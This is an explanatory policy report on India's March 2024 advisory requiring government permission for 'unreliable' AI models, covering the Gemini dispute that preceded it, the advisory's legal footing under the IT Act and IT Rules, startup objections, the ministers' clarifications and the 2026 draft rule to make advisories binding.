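# India's March 2024 AI advisory and the withdrawal of its permission requirement

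## The platform rules and the Gemini dispute that preceded the advisory

On 1 March 2024 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) sent online companies a letter telling them to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to users in India. MeitY called the letter an advisory. On 15 March, after two weeks of protest from startups, investors and lawyers, it issued a revised advisory without the permission requirement. India had no AI statute, and in both letters MeitY relied on rules it had written to settle when a company is liable for what its users post.

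Ashwini Vaishnaw headed MeitY as cabinet minister and also held the railways and communications portfolios. Rajeev Chandrasekhar served under him as minister of state, the junior rank, and also held posts in the ministries for skills and water. News reports often call Chandrasekhar simply "the IT minister". He led the ministry's talks with platforms about AI-generated fakes and made most of the official statements in this affair.

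### Intermediaries and safe harbour

The Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act) governs online services in India. Section 2(w) defines an intermediary as anyone who receives, stores or transmits electronic records on behalf of another person, or provides a service related to those records. In *Analysis*, the lawyer Tripathy (2024) lists telecom and web-hosting companies, search engines, payment sites, online marketplaces and cyber cafes as examples.

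In 2021 MeitY made the IT Rules under the Act to set out what intermediaries must do. Under these rules, a social media intermediary is one whose main or only business is letting users interact. If it has 5 million registered users in India, it is a "significant" social media intermediary and has extra duties. For instance, it must appoint a Chief Compliance Officer, a senior employee living in India who is personally liable in proceedings over user content if the company neglects its due diligence.

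A firm stands to lose the safe harbour in section 79 of the Act. UNODC's *Exemption from liability of intermediary in certain cases* (2000), a copy of the section in a United Nations legal database, gives the terms. An intermediary is not liable for "third party information" that it hosts or makes available if it meets two conditions. It must either only provide access to a communication system, or refrain from starting the transmission, choosing the receiver, or selecting or modifying the content. It must also observe due diligence and follow any guidelines the central government prescribes. The firm loses this protection if it helped to bring about the unlawful act, or if it learns of unlawful material on its service and fails to remove it quickly.

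Rule 3 of MeitY's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021* (2021) sets out what due diligence means. The most relevant clause, Rule 3(1)(b), lists eleven kinds of content, including obscene material, material harmful to children, copyright infringement, impersonation, threats to public order or to India's sovereignty, and misinformation communicated "knowingly and intentionally". The last item on the list covers anything that violates any law in force.

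Until October 2022, an intermediary only had to tell its users not to post such things. MeitY then required "reasonable efforts" to stop them, and in April 2023 it inserted the words "by itself", which arguably extend the duty to what a firm publishes itself. In the Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws* (2024), Prateek Waghre, head of the digital-rights group Internet Freedom Foundation, objected that MeitY never explained what efforts would be enough and never defined misinformation, a word that normally implies the speaker did not mean to deceive. In *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, Sinha (2024) counted 17 pending petitions challenging the rules' constitutional validity.

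If a user uploads a doctored clip in which a local shopkeeper seems to confess to selling fake medicine, the video site is not liable merely for hosting it, provided that the site has told users that impersonation is prohibited and has made reasonable efforts to prevent it. If the shopkeeper complains, the site has 24 hours to take practicable steps to remove the clip, because it contains a morphed image of the person complaining. If a court orders the removal, the site has at most 36 hours. If the site leaves the clip up, it loses safe harbour under rule 7, and the shopkeeper can take legal action against the site as well as the uploader.

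Rule 7 removes a firm's protection from liability and exposes it to ordinary law, including the Indian Penal Code, but sets no fine of its own. Someone must still show that the content broke a law and that the firm is responsible for it.

Chatbots do not fit this scheme well. The user types the question, but the company's model composes the answer, so it is hard to call the answer third-party information or to claim that the company played no part in selecting its content. On that reading, safe harbour never covered chatbot output, and a threat to withdraw it would have no force, though the company might be directly liable, as a publisher is, for any offence the text amounted to. Tripathy still treats OpenAI's ChatGPT as an intermediary, without arguing the point. MeitY's minister took the same view of Google's chatbot in February 2024.

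### From "no law" to the deepfake advisories

A year earlier, on 5 April 2023, Vaishnaw had told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, in a written answer that the government was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of artificial intelligence", Deccan Herald reported. He acknowledged bias, privacy violations and unclear responsibility for harm. In response, he cited efforts to standardise good practice and a series of papers on responsible AI from NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. According to Inc42's *Despite Concerns And Risks, No Plans To Regulate AI*, the answer came a few days after Sridhar Vembu, chief executive of the software company Zoho, had asked the government to act immediately to regulate AI.

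That position lasted about two months. Udayavani's *Why India can afford to wait and watch before regulating AI* (2023) describes a "U-turn" in which MeitY indicated that it would regulate AI after all, through a Digital India Act, the planned successor to the IT Act. The new Act did not arrive, so in practice the platform rules had to serve in place of an AI law. On 6 December 2023, Chandrasekhar told the Lok Sabha, in MeitY's *Problems Arising by the Use of AI* (2023), that new technologies needed guardrails and that the IT Act and IT Rules already provided a framework against harm to users.

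MeitY had already begun to use them that way. In early November 2023 a deepfake video of the actress Rashmika Mandanna stepping into a lift spread across social media. Someone had used AI to alter a clip by a British-based influencer. On 7 November MeitY sent an advisory telling significant social media intermediaries to identify such material and remove it within 36 hours of a report, according to a news agency story in LatestLY (2023). (Sinha gives the limit as 24 hours, which is the figure in the IT Rules for complaints about morphed images.) MeitY also warned in the advisory that firms that did not comply could lose their section 79 protection, according to Daily Excelsior's *Govt issues advisory to social media platforms over deepfakes*.

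Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke publicly about the danger of deepfakes on 17 November, and Chandrasekhar held two rounds of talks with the industry. A second advisory followed on 26 December, this time to all intermediaries. FinTech BizNews' *Comply With IT Rules, Intermediaries Advised* (2023) printed the ministry's announcement, which described the advisory's contents as procedures that government and industry had "agreed to".

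MeitY's *Regulating AI and Deepfakes* (2024), Chandrasekhar's reply to the upper house on 2 February 2024, lists nine directions from the December letter. Firms were to find and remove misinformation and impersonations, including deepfakes, and give users a simple way to report violations. They were to obey the government-appointed committees that hear appeals over content complaints, and keep out advertisements for illegal loan and betting apps. They also had to remind users at every login what content was banned.

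The login reminder went beyond the rules, which require a firm to notify users of the consequences of a breach at least once a year. MeitY nonetheless told Parliament that a firm that failed to follow the letter's directions would lose safe harbour "automatically". The ministry was thus using the heaviest consequence it had to enforce a request that exceeded the rules, two months before it tried the same with AI models.

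The March 1 advisory dates this second letter to 26 December, as do Chandrasekhar's reply of 2 February and a further parliamentary answer from MeitY (2024). There is no good reason to doubt them, although *MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024), by the law firm JSA, gives 23 December. According to JURIST's *India government issues advisory to combat deepfakes on social media platforms* (2023), MeitY did not release the full text at the time, which may explain the discrepancy. JURIST also noted that Vaishnaw had promised dedicated deepfake regulations in November and had produced no draft. Chandrasekhar said the ministry would watch compliance over the coming weeks and amend the rules or the law "if and when required".

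### "Is Modi a fascist?"

In February 2024 a journalist posted screenshots on X of an exchange with Google's chatbot Gemini, which had recently been renamed from Bard. When asked "Is Modi a fascist?", Gemini replied that Modi was "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist". It attributed the accusations to several factors, including the Hindu nationalist ideology of Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a crackdown on dissent and the use of violence against religious minorities.

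When the journalist asked the same question about Donald Trump and the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Gemini gave no clear answer, Deccan Herald's *Is Modi fascist?* (2024) reported. The journalist complained about the contrast with its answer about Modi. Later accounts have muddled the exchange. The Reuters Institute names Xi Jinping instead of Zelenskyy, and The Wire reported that Gemini had said yes, although the quoted reply does not amount to a yes.

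Chandrasekhar responded on 23 February, within 12 hours of the journalist's appeal to him. He posted that Gemini's answers were "direct violations of Rule 3(1)(b)" and of "several provisions of the Criminal code", and tagged Google and his own ministry. Scroll's *'IT Act violation', says Union minister on Google AI tool's reply* (2024) reproduced the post.

Chandrasekhar did not explain which part of the rule Gemini had broken, and no part fits easily. MeitY had removed defamation from the list in October 2022. The misinformation clause requires someone to spread a falsehood knowingly and intentionally, whereas Gemini had reported the view of certain experts. Nover (2024), in *A warning from India*, called the reply "a mere synopsis of expert opinion". The same clause also covers statements about government business that an official fact-check unit has marked as false, and the Reuters Institute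 suggests that Chandrasekhar had this in mind. But according to Tripathy, the government did not designate the unit until 20 March 2024, nearly four weeks after the post. The only remaining candidate is the catch-all for breaches of other laws, but the minister did not name a section of the criminal code.

The evidence of bias was also weak. Pranesh Prakash, a technology policy expert, pointed out in Scroll that language models are not deterministic, so the same prompt can produce different answers at different times. Three screenshots show that Gemini treated three politicians unequally on one occasion, but they cannot establish that it was consistently biased.

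The next day, Google said in a statement quoted by Outlook India that it had "worked quickly to address this issue" and that Gemini "may not always be reliable" on current events and political topics. Chandrasekhar objected to this disclaimer, posting "Sorry, unreliable does not exempt you from law", according to The Tribune. He added that India's citizens were not to be experimented on with "unreliable platforms/algorithms/models".

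The Free Press Journal's *Google Apologizes For AI Misstep, Admits Gemini's Unreliability On PM Modi Query* reports that the minister later said the government had sent Google a notice and the company had apologised in reply. Google's public statement contains no apology, so the claim that it apologised rests on the minister's word.

The dispute came weeks before a general election in which Modi was seeking a third term. Almost a billion people were eligible to vote, in seven phases from 19 April to 1 June. A few weeks after the dispute, Google restricted the election-related questions that Gemini would answer, including in India, citing "an abundance of caution".

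### How far Gemini explains the advisory

MeitY issued the 1 March advisory seven days after Chandrasekhar's first post about Gemini. The best evidence of a connection is the minister's own remarks, which show that he at least saw the advisory and the Gemini dispute as parts of one subject. On 2 March, while speaking about the advisory, he brought up Gemini although nothing in the deepfake debate had prompted him to. ThePrint quoted him as saying, "The episode of Google Gemini is very embarrassing", and he added that calling a platform under trial and unreliable was no excuse to escape prosecution.

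Commentators connected the advisory to the Gemini dispute, some more cautiously than others. JSA wrote that the advisory followed a strong response by MeitY to the dispute and also built on the December letter. The Reuters Institute said only that the incident "could" have been a catalyst. Sinha and Scroll's *What do a minister's threats against Google's chatbot mean for AI* discussed the two events together and noted that the advisory came after the dispute.

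The Gemini dispute seems to be the source of the advisory's permission requirement, if not of the whole letter, though the evidence is circumstantial. MeitY had been sending advisories about AI-made content since November and had promised to follow up the December one, which, as Sinha notes, the March text refers to directly. With an election coming, a third advisory of some kind was likely anyway. But none of the nine directions that Chandrasekhar listed in February concerns the testing or reliability of AI models. On 24 February he called Gemini "unreliable", a word taken from Google's own disclaimer, and within a week it was the test for which models needed the government's permission.

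## What the March 1 advisory required and whether it was binding

Sandip Chatterjee, who coordinated MeitY's cyber law group, signed the two-page letter of 1 March. In it the ministry complained that companies were failing in their due diligence under the IT Rules, but it gave no example and did not mention Gemini. The instructions in MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024) range in wording from "must" to "may".

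| Subject | What MeitY told firms to do | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful content | Ensure that AI tools do not let users post or share content listed in Rule 3(1)(b), or break the IT Act | "advised" |
| Bias and elections | Keep all bias and discrimination out of their services, and avoid endangering "the integrity of the electoral process" | "advised" |
| Permission | Get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing / unreliable" AI to users in India | "must" |
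| Labelling | Label the "possible and inherent fallibility or unreliability" of the output before release | "must" |
| Consent popup | Use a popup to give users the same warning | "may" |
| Notice to users | Tell users that unlawful material can cost them their content or account and lead to punishment | "must" |
| Synthetic content | Attach a label or permanent metadata to anything that could serve as misinformation or a deepfake | "advised" |
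| Report | File an action taken-cum-status report within 15 days | "requested" |

MeitY introduced the list containing the "must" clauses with the words "hereby advised". Read literally, the permission requirement was therefore advice, even though it was worded as an obligation.

### Where the letter went beyond the rules

Even the clause on unlawful content, which cites Rule 3(1)(b), was stricter than the rule, because MeitY told firms to "ensure" a result where the rule requires reasonable efforts. A company that had trained its chatbot to refuse dangerous requests could have satisfied the rule but still fallen short of the advisory if a user got around that training.

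Rule 3(1)(b) contains no general ban on bias. Tripathy doubts that anyone could fully comply with the same instruction in the revised advisory. Bias can enter a system at any point from design to deployment, and some of it appears only once people use the product. Many Indian languages also give nouns a gender, so a check designed for English will not work for them. Tripathy is less worried about the election clause, since the rules already cover misinformation. But MeitY did not limit that clause to falsehoods, and a firm could not tell from it whether an accurate but damaging answer about a candidate counted as a threat to the electoral process.

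The metadata clause covered text, sound and pictures that "may be used potentially as misinformation or deepfake", a description that fits almost any fluent paragraph or realistic image. MeitY wanted the marker to show that the material came from the firm's system "or" to identify the user, the firm and the "creator or first originator". If the "or" offers a choice, marking the material as machine-made was enough; otherwise, every generated picture had to be traceable to a person. Tripathy expected tagging to be slow and expensive, asked whether the metadata would itself count as personal data, and recalled that WhatsApp had had technical trouble identifying where messages originated.

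### Trying to get permission

The advisory did not make clear whom it covered. MeitY addressed it to "intermediaries / platforms", but neither the IT Act nor the IT Rules define a platform. The permission clause names no addressee. It covers the "use" of certain models and their "availability to the users on Indian Internet", whoever provides them. If an Indian company had planned to release a Hindi tutoring chatbot on 2 March 2024, a cautious lawyer would have assumed that the chatbot was covered. On 4 March, Chandrasekhar said that startups did not need to ask for permission, but the advisory contains no such exception.

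It is also unclear whether the tutor is "under-testing". Developers go on testing and changing their models after release, so a broad reading of the term would cover every product permanently. If the term covers only trial versions, the company needs some way to show that its trials are over. Tripathy points out that India had no testing standard, certification or recognised laboratory for AI, and no regulatory sandbox, in which firms try out products under official supervision. The clause also extends to "software(s) or algorithm(s)", so it might have covered a shopping site's experiment with a new way of ranking products.

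The term "unreliable" is even harder to apply. MeitY required companies to label the output's "inherent" fallibility, but if these models are inherently fallible, they are all unreliable and all need permission. A company that complies by printing "this tutor can make mistakes" under its chat window supplies evidence that its product needs the government's approval.

Every language model available in 2024 made mistakes. The Internet Governance Project cited Krutrim, an Indian chatbot released shortly before the letter, whose users found inaccurate and invented answers, though it attracted less attention than Gemini had. Whether a model is reliable depends on the task and the rate of error that is tolerable for it. A model that gets one fact in two hundred wrong may be good enough to summarise film plots but not to recommend doses of medicine. MeitY specified neither a task nor an error rate,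 which left the decision to whichever official received the application.

The advisory required the permission of "the Government of India" but did not say which official would grant it. It gave Chatterjee's telephone number and email address without directing applications there, and it contained no form, list of required documents or criteria for a decision. MeitY set itself no deadline and did not explain whether permission for one version of a model would cover the next. Firms were told to comply "with immediate effect", so a company whose chatbot was already in use might have had to withdraw it while it waited for permission. The advisory also required a report by 16 March on the action taken, and a company still waiting could have reported little except that it had applied and received no answer.

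Sinha concluded that the vague terms made meaningful compliance "almost impossible" because no law defines them and they have no accepted meaning in the scientific literature. JSA said, more mildly, that the missing parameters made voluntary compliance difficult. Tripathy contrasted the clause with the October 2023 US executive order on AI, which required developers to disclose safety test results to the government but did not require them to obtain a licence.

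### Whether the letter could bind anyone

The first legal objection to the permission requirement is that MeitY cited no power to demand prior approval, as Sinha noted. The advisory named the IT Act and the IT Rules in its subject line and cited Rule 3(1)(b) for unlawful content. JSA found one provision on advisories, Rule 13, but doubted that it gave MeitY that power because it deals with guidance to publishers, which in the IT Rules means news outlets and streaming services.

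MeitY's best argument that the advisory was binding would have been the condition in section 79 that firms follow the central government's guidelines. Tripathy traces the power to issue such guidelines to section 87 of the Act. But section 87 gives the government power to make rules, which it must lay before both Houses of Parliament. The advisory was a letter from a ministry official and did not go through that process.

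The other premise is that an advisory cannot create a duty that is not already in the law. Sinha described advisories as clarifications of existing law, without the statutory force of a notification, the formal instrument the government uses to bring rules into effect. JSA wrote that a "plethora" of Indian judgments had held advisories to be non-binding, though it named none. It also reported that both ministers, Vaishnaw and Chandrasekhar, had confirmed that the March 1 advisory was not binding.

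Sarkar, Srivastava and colleagues make a constitutional version of this argument in *CCG NLUD's Written Submission*, a 2026 response to the ministry from a research centre at National Law University Delhi. They rely on *Shreya Singhal*, the Supreme Court's 2015 judgment on online speech, to argue that a firm must act on a court order or a government notification. Article 13 of the Constitution counts notifications as law but does not mention advisories. This reading of "notification" is open to challenge, because section 79 uses the phrase "being notified" by the government, which may only mean being told. They also make a more basic argument that does not depend on this reading, which is that only Parliament or a body acting within limits set by Parliament can impose obligations.

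If both premises hold, a firm could lawfully have ignored the permission requirement. Tripathy reads the revised advisory more cautiously, saying it may not bind anyone by itself, but a firm that disregards it could breach its due diligence obligations under the rules, which authorities could enforce. This reasoning applies to some clauses of the March 1 advisory more than others. A firm that ignored the instruction to warn users about unlawful content risked breaching Rule 3 even without the advisory, which would only help to prove that the firm had been warned. The permission requirement had no corresponding rule, so a prosecutor would have had to persuade a court that due diligence includes a duty found only in the advisory.

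MeitY's threat fits this reading, because it warned of prosecution for non-compliance with "the provisions of the IT Act and/or IT Rules" rather than with the letter. Still, after what MeitY had told Parliament about its December letter, a large platform had reason to comply before contesting the requirement, even if the ministry's case was weak. The permission requirement was therefore not binding law, but it could have delayed a product.

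### Whether a chatbot is an intermediary

All of this matters only to a firm that is an intermediary. A user's question is an electronic record, and the chatbot company receives it, usually stores it and provides a service concerning it. The definition in section 2(w) is therefore wide enough to include the company, at least with respect to the question.

The chatbot's answer is a different record, generated by the company's own model. Most of the businesses named in the definition of an intermediary carry or arrange other people's material. Even a search engine, the closest of them to a chatbot, mostly points to pages that others have written. The most defensible reading is that a company can be an intermediary for some of its activities and an author for the rest. It would have Rule 3 duties over files that users upload or conversations they share publicly, but no immunity for text its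 model generates.

A developer that only supplies a model for other firms' apps fits the definition less well, because it may never deal with the users. Tripathy expected the duties to reach such developers anyway, because app makers would demand warranties, audits and indemnities in their contracts. The Internet Governance Project noted that the IT Rules do not explicitly classify AI models as intermediaries or publishers, and thought a court challenge was possible.

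The government has since become less certain than Chandrasekhar was when he accused Gemini of violating Rule 3(1)(b). On 29 July 2026 Jitin Prasada, by then minister of state at MeitY, was asked in the Lok Sabha whether chatbots are intermediaries. According to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), he replied that this depends on "the nature of the service provided" and the functions the system performs. He was also asked about separate guidelines to distinguish systems that lead users to other people's content from systems that generate their own, but he offered no such distinction. Yet the rules that MeitY amended in February 2026 require intermediaries to stop users from "creating" or "generating" unlawful synthetic material, which makes sense only if some providers of generative tools are intermediaries.

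Officials have meanwhile begun to question the status of much older services. Hindustan Times' *Centre questions Meta's 'intermediary' status over Facebook, Instagram ads* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the government disputed whether Meta acts as an intermediary for the advertisements it carries. In November a senior official argued that a site which uses algorithms to rank or promote posts is "no longer just a pipeline" and should not have blanket protection, according to Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026). Those talks were preliminary, and the change would require amending the Act. But if ranking users' posts is too active a role for safe harbour, generating new text must be too.

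### The 2026 proposal to make advisories binding

On 30 March 2026 MeitY published draft amendments that would make its advisories legally binding. *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders* (2026) proposes a new Rule 3(4) requiring intermediaries to follow the ministry's written instructions about their duties, whether they are called orders, guidelines or advisories. Compliance would become part of due diligence under section 79, so a firm could lose safe harbour solely for ignoring an advisory.

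MeitY called the amendments "clarificatory and procedural", but ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) describes a larger change. It reports that no rule had previously tied safe harbour explicitly to obeying advisories, and that platforms could contest them or delay without a defined legal consequence. In its own notice, the ministry says one aim is to "strengthen enforceability". That is hard to reconcile with its claim to Parliament in 2024 that firms that disobeyed already lost their protection automatically.

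The digital-rights group SFLC.in warned in its *Initial Statement on the Draft Information Technology* that advisories like the one on AI models would bind firms if MeitY issued them after the new rule took effect. It is doubtful that the permission requirement would bind firms even then. Under the draft, an advisory must specify its legal basis, its scope and what compliance involves, and must be consistent with the Act and the rules. It must also concern the implementation, interpretation or operation of requirements already in the rules. The March 1 advisory cited no basis for requiring permission, left "platform" undefined and described no procedure, and the rules contained no approval requirement for it to implement. The instructions on unlawful content and notice to users would be much more likely to qualify.

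These conditions would protect a firm only if someone enforced them. The draft does not provide for judicial review before an advisory takes effect, so a company that thought an instruction improper would have to either challenge it in court or disobey it and risk losing its safe harbour. Amnesty International's *Submission on Draft Amendments to the Information Technology* (2026) added that MeitY would not have to publish its instructions, and that firms might remove lawful content as a precaution.

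Sarkar and colleagues argue that the new Rule 3(4) would itself be unlawful. They say section 87 lets the government make rules about the steps that due diligence involves, but not a rule that makes all its future instructions binding in advance. They say the rule would also let the ministry avoid laying those instructions before Parliament. They cite the Bombay High Court's 2024 decision in *Kunal Kamra*, which found that the government had exceeded its section 87 powers when it created an official fact-check unit. The case is a strong precedent, although the fact-check rule concerned the truth of statements about government business and Rule 3(4) concerns the ministry's instructions in general. The Internet Freedom Foundation also objected that the instructions were "not anchored" to the Act's rule-making powers, ThePrint reported.

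MeitY extended the consultation twice and closed it on 7 May. One official estimated that it had received between 4,000 and 7,000 emails. Companies including Google, Meta and ShareChat attended a closed meeting in April, where participants asked whether they would now lose safe harbour if they ignored any written direction. ThePrint's *Govt to notify amendments to IT Rules by May-end* (2026) reports that the official expected the final rules within days and indicated that the most contested provisions would stay.

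That date passed. Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reports, citing an official, that by 22 August the ministry was considering bringing Rule 3(4) into force separately from the other amendments. By early December no report had appeared that it had done so, and MeitY was still issuing advisories under the old arrangement. The latest, described in Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026), called on platforms to share government takedown notices with the users affected.

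## The objections of startups and investors, and the minister's clarification

Founders and investors criticized the permission requirement over the weekend of 2 and 3 March 2024, before either minister had narrowed it. Martin Casado, a partner at the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called it a "travesty" and "anti innovation", according to CoinGeek. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India".

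Pratik Desai, founder of Kisan AI, which gives farmers advice through AI, was training a low-cost model to recognise pests and crop diseases. Desai had worked full-time on AI for Indian farming for four years and found the advisory "terrible and demotivating", The Wire reported. Bindu Reddy, chief executive of the American firm Abacus.AI, complained that a company would now need approval just to deploy an open-source model with 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. Reddy expected forms in triplicate and thought the process would help monopolies.

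### Whether approval favours large firms

Reddy's last point became the startups' main argument. Sinha quotes several of them complaining that the advisory "kills startups" and leaves the field to "giant corporations" that can pay for testing and approval. Others warned of a new "licence raj", the Indian name for the system of industrial permits that the government largely dismantled in 1991.

The reasoning is that an application costs about the same whoever files it. If approval took three months, Google could wait and earn money from its other products, but a startup with a year's cash would spend a quarter of it before releasing anything.

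Nobody had figures to support this, as the rule was only a few days old and had no application process. The critics argued mostly from earlier cases. The columnist Mihir Sharma, in *India’s AI regulators need scalpels, not hammers*, recalled that India had banned or heavily restricted drones until 2021, and that in 2008 the central bank had allowed only registered banks to offer mobile payments. The drone rules show that Indian regulation can hold back an industry, but not that it favours large firms. The payments rule is better evidence, because it reserved a new market for established companies.

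On 5 March, a law firm brought 20 founders, investors and lawyers together in Bengaluru. According to Ikigai Law's *A Roundtable On AI* (2024), the founders also compared the advisory to India's data protection law, under which they had to pay for a data protection officer even if their product was unlikely to harm anyone. Everyone present considered the advisory a "knee-jerk" response.

In Inc42's article *Is India Ready To Foster The GenAI Revolution?*, Tanuj Bhojwani, head of the AI group People+AI, said that some deals and partnerships were facing delays while Western partners waited for clarity. This was the only direct evidence of damage, and Bhojwani named no deals. Most investors in the article saw no harm to Indian startups for the time being, but Inc42 published it after MeitY had dropped the permission requirement, so they may have felt differently in the first week of March.

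One of those investors, Arjun Rao of the venture firm Speciale Invest, defended the government. He took the advisory as a reminder to build AI responsibly and said that it had not affected investor sentiment. Mihir Sharma criticized the advisory but thought the government had legitimate worries, because an election was near and officials suspected that American platforms were not trying hard enough to limit misinformation. He added that nobody in New Delhi would complain if pressure on foreign platforms gave Indian rivals a "leg up". This was his interpretation of official motives, and neither minister gave it as a reason for the advisory.

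### What the ministers said on 4 March

Chandrasekhar had at first defended the requirement in general terms. On 2 March he said India was moving to a regime in which "a lot of rigour is needed before a product is launched", and compared AI with cars and microprocessors. The comparison supports testing before release, but car makers can look up the tests their cars must pass, whereas MeitY had published none for AI.

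Two days later he narrowed the requirement in a post on X. He wrote that the advisory was aimed at "significant platforms" and that seeking permission was "only for large platforms and will not apply to startups". He described seeking permission, labelling a product and getting users' consent as an "insurance policy" for platforms that consumers could otherwise sue.

Chandrasekhar's second post that day was less conciliatory. He blamed "noise and confusion" on people who he said should know better, and ended with a shrugging emoji, as Sinha noted. He reminded firms that they already had duties under IT and criminal law. In the version that Inc42 quoted, he wrote that their best protection was "to use labelling and explicit consent", and that a major platform should also get permission before deploying anything "error prone".

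Vaishnaw, the cabinet minister, gave a different account at an event in New Delhi. Lokmat Times' *Ministry brought advisory on AI in interest of citizens' safety* (2024) reports him saying that the advisory applied to models on social media platforms and not to people working on AI "in sectors like healthcare or agriculture". He justified it as protecting citizens and the democratic process, and complained of companies that had released models without proper testing and apologised later. Inc42's *Amid Outcry From Startups, Centre Exempts Healthcare, Agri Platforms* reports him saying that it was not a "regulatory framework" but advice to "test your (AI) model before launching".

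That summary makes the letter sound milder than it was. MeitY had told firms to get permission for models still under test and had threatened them with prosecution. It had not told them to test their models. The two ministers also defined the advisory's scope differently, Chandrasekhar by company size and Vaishnaw by the model's purpose.

One possible reason for the confusion is that the requirement did not originate in MeitY. *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024) reports an official's claim that the advisory resulted from another agency's influence. The official was anonymous and did not name the agency, and by then people at MeitY had good reason to disown the advisory.

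Politics may also explain why both ministers reassured startups so quickly. That same weekend, Google had removed apps by ten Indian developers from its Play Store in a dispute over fees, and Vaishnaw was pressing it to restore them, according to a second report in The Wire (2024). The government would have struggled to defend Indian startups against Google while imposing a rule that the startups said would benefit Google.

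Deccan Herald (2024) reported that Desai welcomed the exemption as "a good start" and asked the government to define a startup by revenue and number of users. Rohit Agarwal, chief executive of the AI infrastructure startup Portkey.AI, thought the exemption was as impulsive as the advisory. At the Bengaluru meeting, lawyers said that such statements by ministers do not calm matters. Startups valued at $1 billion or more could not tell whether they now counted as "large platforms".

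The Fifth Elephant, an Indian developer community, collected such complaints for the ministry in Hasgeek's *AI ecosystem feedback on MeitY’s Advisory*. Most of the nine concerns it listed were about undefined terms and missing procedures. The community also asked whether firms that had not received the letter, which MeitY had not published, still had to file a compliance report. It also asked whether the minister's posts had legal force when the ministry had not officially announced their contents.

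The community asked MeitY to extend the deadline until it had consulted the public and clarified the advisory, to hold continuing consultations with startups, developers, lawyers and social scientists, and to answer the concerns in an official clarification. As part of the last request, it also asked MeitY to reconsider the compliance clause until enforceable regulations were ready. The Fifth Elephant did not ask the government to leave AI unregulated, and several of the advisory's critics wanted rules of some kind. Ishan Sharma, founder of the startup Dubpro.AI, said the government should have established a benchmarking protocol first.

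### Who needed permission

The letter and the two ministers give different answers for four products that Indians could have been using in March 2024.

| Product | The letter | Chandrasekhar | Vaishnaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini | Permission, if "unreliable" | Permission | Probably permission |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | Permission, if "unreliable" | Depends on the meaning of "significant" | Unclear |
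| Ola's Krutrim | Permission | Unclear | Unclear |
| A small farm-advice startup | Permission, if "under-testing" or "unreliable" | Exempt | Exempt |

Gemini is the easiest case. Google is large by any definition and had said that Gemini might not always be reliable. On a strict reading, Vaishnaw's clarification left Gemini out because it is not a social media service, but his complaint about companies that apologise after releasing untested models suggests that he meant to include it.

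Chandrasekhar never defined "significant". Sinha assumes that he meant significant social media intermediaries, a category ChatGPT does not fit well because its users interact with a model and not with one another. On that reading, Google would count as a significant platform because it has YouTube, and OpenAI might not, although their chatbots do much the same thing. If Chandrasekhar only meant "large", both companies needed permission, since ChatGPT had a very large audience too. *India Warns Devs*, an article in an AI newsletter, raised the same doubt about Vaishnaw's version, since it was unclear whether ChatGPT counted as a social platform.

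The letter's wording fits Krutrim better than any of the others, because the chatbot was under test and, by its founder's account, unreliable. Bhavish Aggarwal, who also founded the ride-hailing company Ola, opened it to the public as a beta, or trial version, on 26 February, four days before the advisory. Inc42 reported that he warned users of "some hallucinations", meaning invented answers. Ravi Jain, Krutrim's head of strategy, later called this problem "the entire reason" for the beta programme, according to Gupta's *Krutrim AI models improving almost every week, says company executive*.

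Yet Krutrim was also a startup, so it was apparently exempt. It had raised $50 million at a valuation of about $1 billion, according to IndianStartupNews' *Bhavish Aggarwal’s AI unicorn Krutrim rolls out beta version of Krutrim Assistant* (2024), which made it one of the unicorns that were unsure whether the exemption covered them. Inc42 reported that Krutrim was not among the firms that received MeitY's letter, which suggests that the ministry did not have it in mind.

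The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) cites the treatment of Krutrim in arguing that a test based on size alone could hinder competition and would not reduce the harm AI causes. The second claim goes too far, because a false answer does more damage if ten million people see it than if ten thousand do, and the IT Rules already impose extra duties on services with many users. But this is a reason to base the test on the number of users, since a startup can have millions and an older company may have few.

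The farm-advice startup seems safest, since Chandrasekhar exempted it for its size and Vaishnaw for its field. The exemption would not help much if the startup had built its product on Gemini or OpenAI's models, because Google or OpenAI might still have to wait for permission to release the next version. Dubpro.AI relied on other firms' models. Ishan Sharma said the company could not afford to build its own and that its business could "plummet" if it lost access to them. A startup that answered farmers' questions through WhatsApp would also have had a problem, because Vaishnaw had said that the advisory applied to models on social media.

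If the startup exemption was real, it removed the first objection to the advisory, that needing approval would crush small firms while large ones paid for it. The burden now fell on large firms, but small firms still depended on those firms' models, and their exemption existed only in ministers' remarks.

### Permission as an insurance policy

When Chandrasekhar compared permission to insurance, he presumably meant that a firm with permission would be safer if a consumer sued. Unlike an insurer, the government was not offering to pay anyone's losses.

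The risk of a lawsuit was real but hard to measure. A practice guide from the legal publisher Chambers says the Consumer Protection Act, 2019 can apply to AI systems if they count as products or services to the customer. According to ThePrint's *Who is liable if AI causes you harm?*, researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras have questioned whether the Act can establish who is responsible when several companies build and deploy a system. The Chambers guide also describes it as doubtful that safe harbour would cover AI-generated content.

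It is much less clear how permission would reduce the risk. Section 79 does not list government permission among its conditions, and MeitY cited no other law that would make permission a defence. The technology lawyer Mishi Choudhary asked Chandrasekhar on X how the government could "provide insurance for a private action between parties".

Suppose a chatbot tells a farmer to use ten times the safe dose of a pesticide, and the farmer loses the crop and sues. The company could show the court its letter of permission, but the court would still have to decide whether the service was defective and whether the company had taken reasonable care. The letter might even help the farmer, because only "under-testing / unreliable" models needed permission. By applying, the company would have told the government in writing that it knew of the problem before the farmer used the chatbot.

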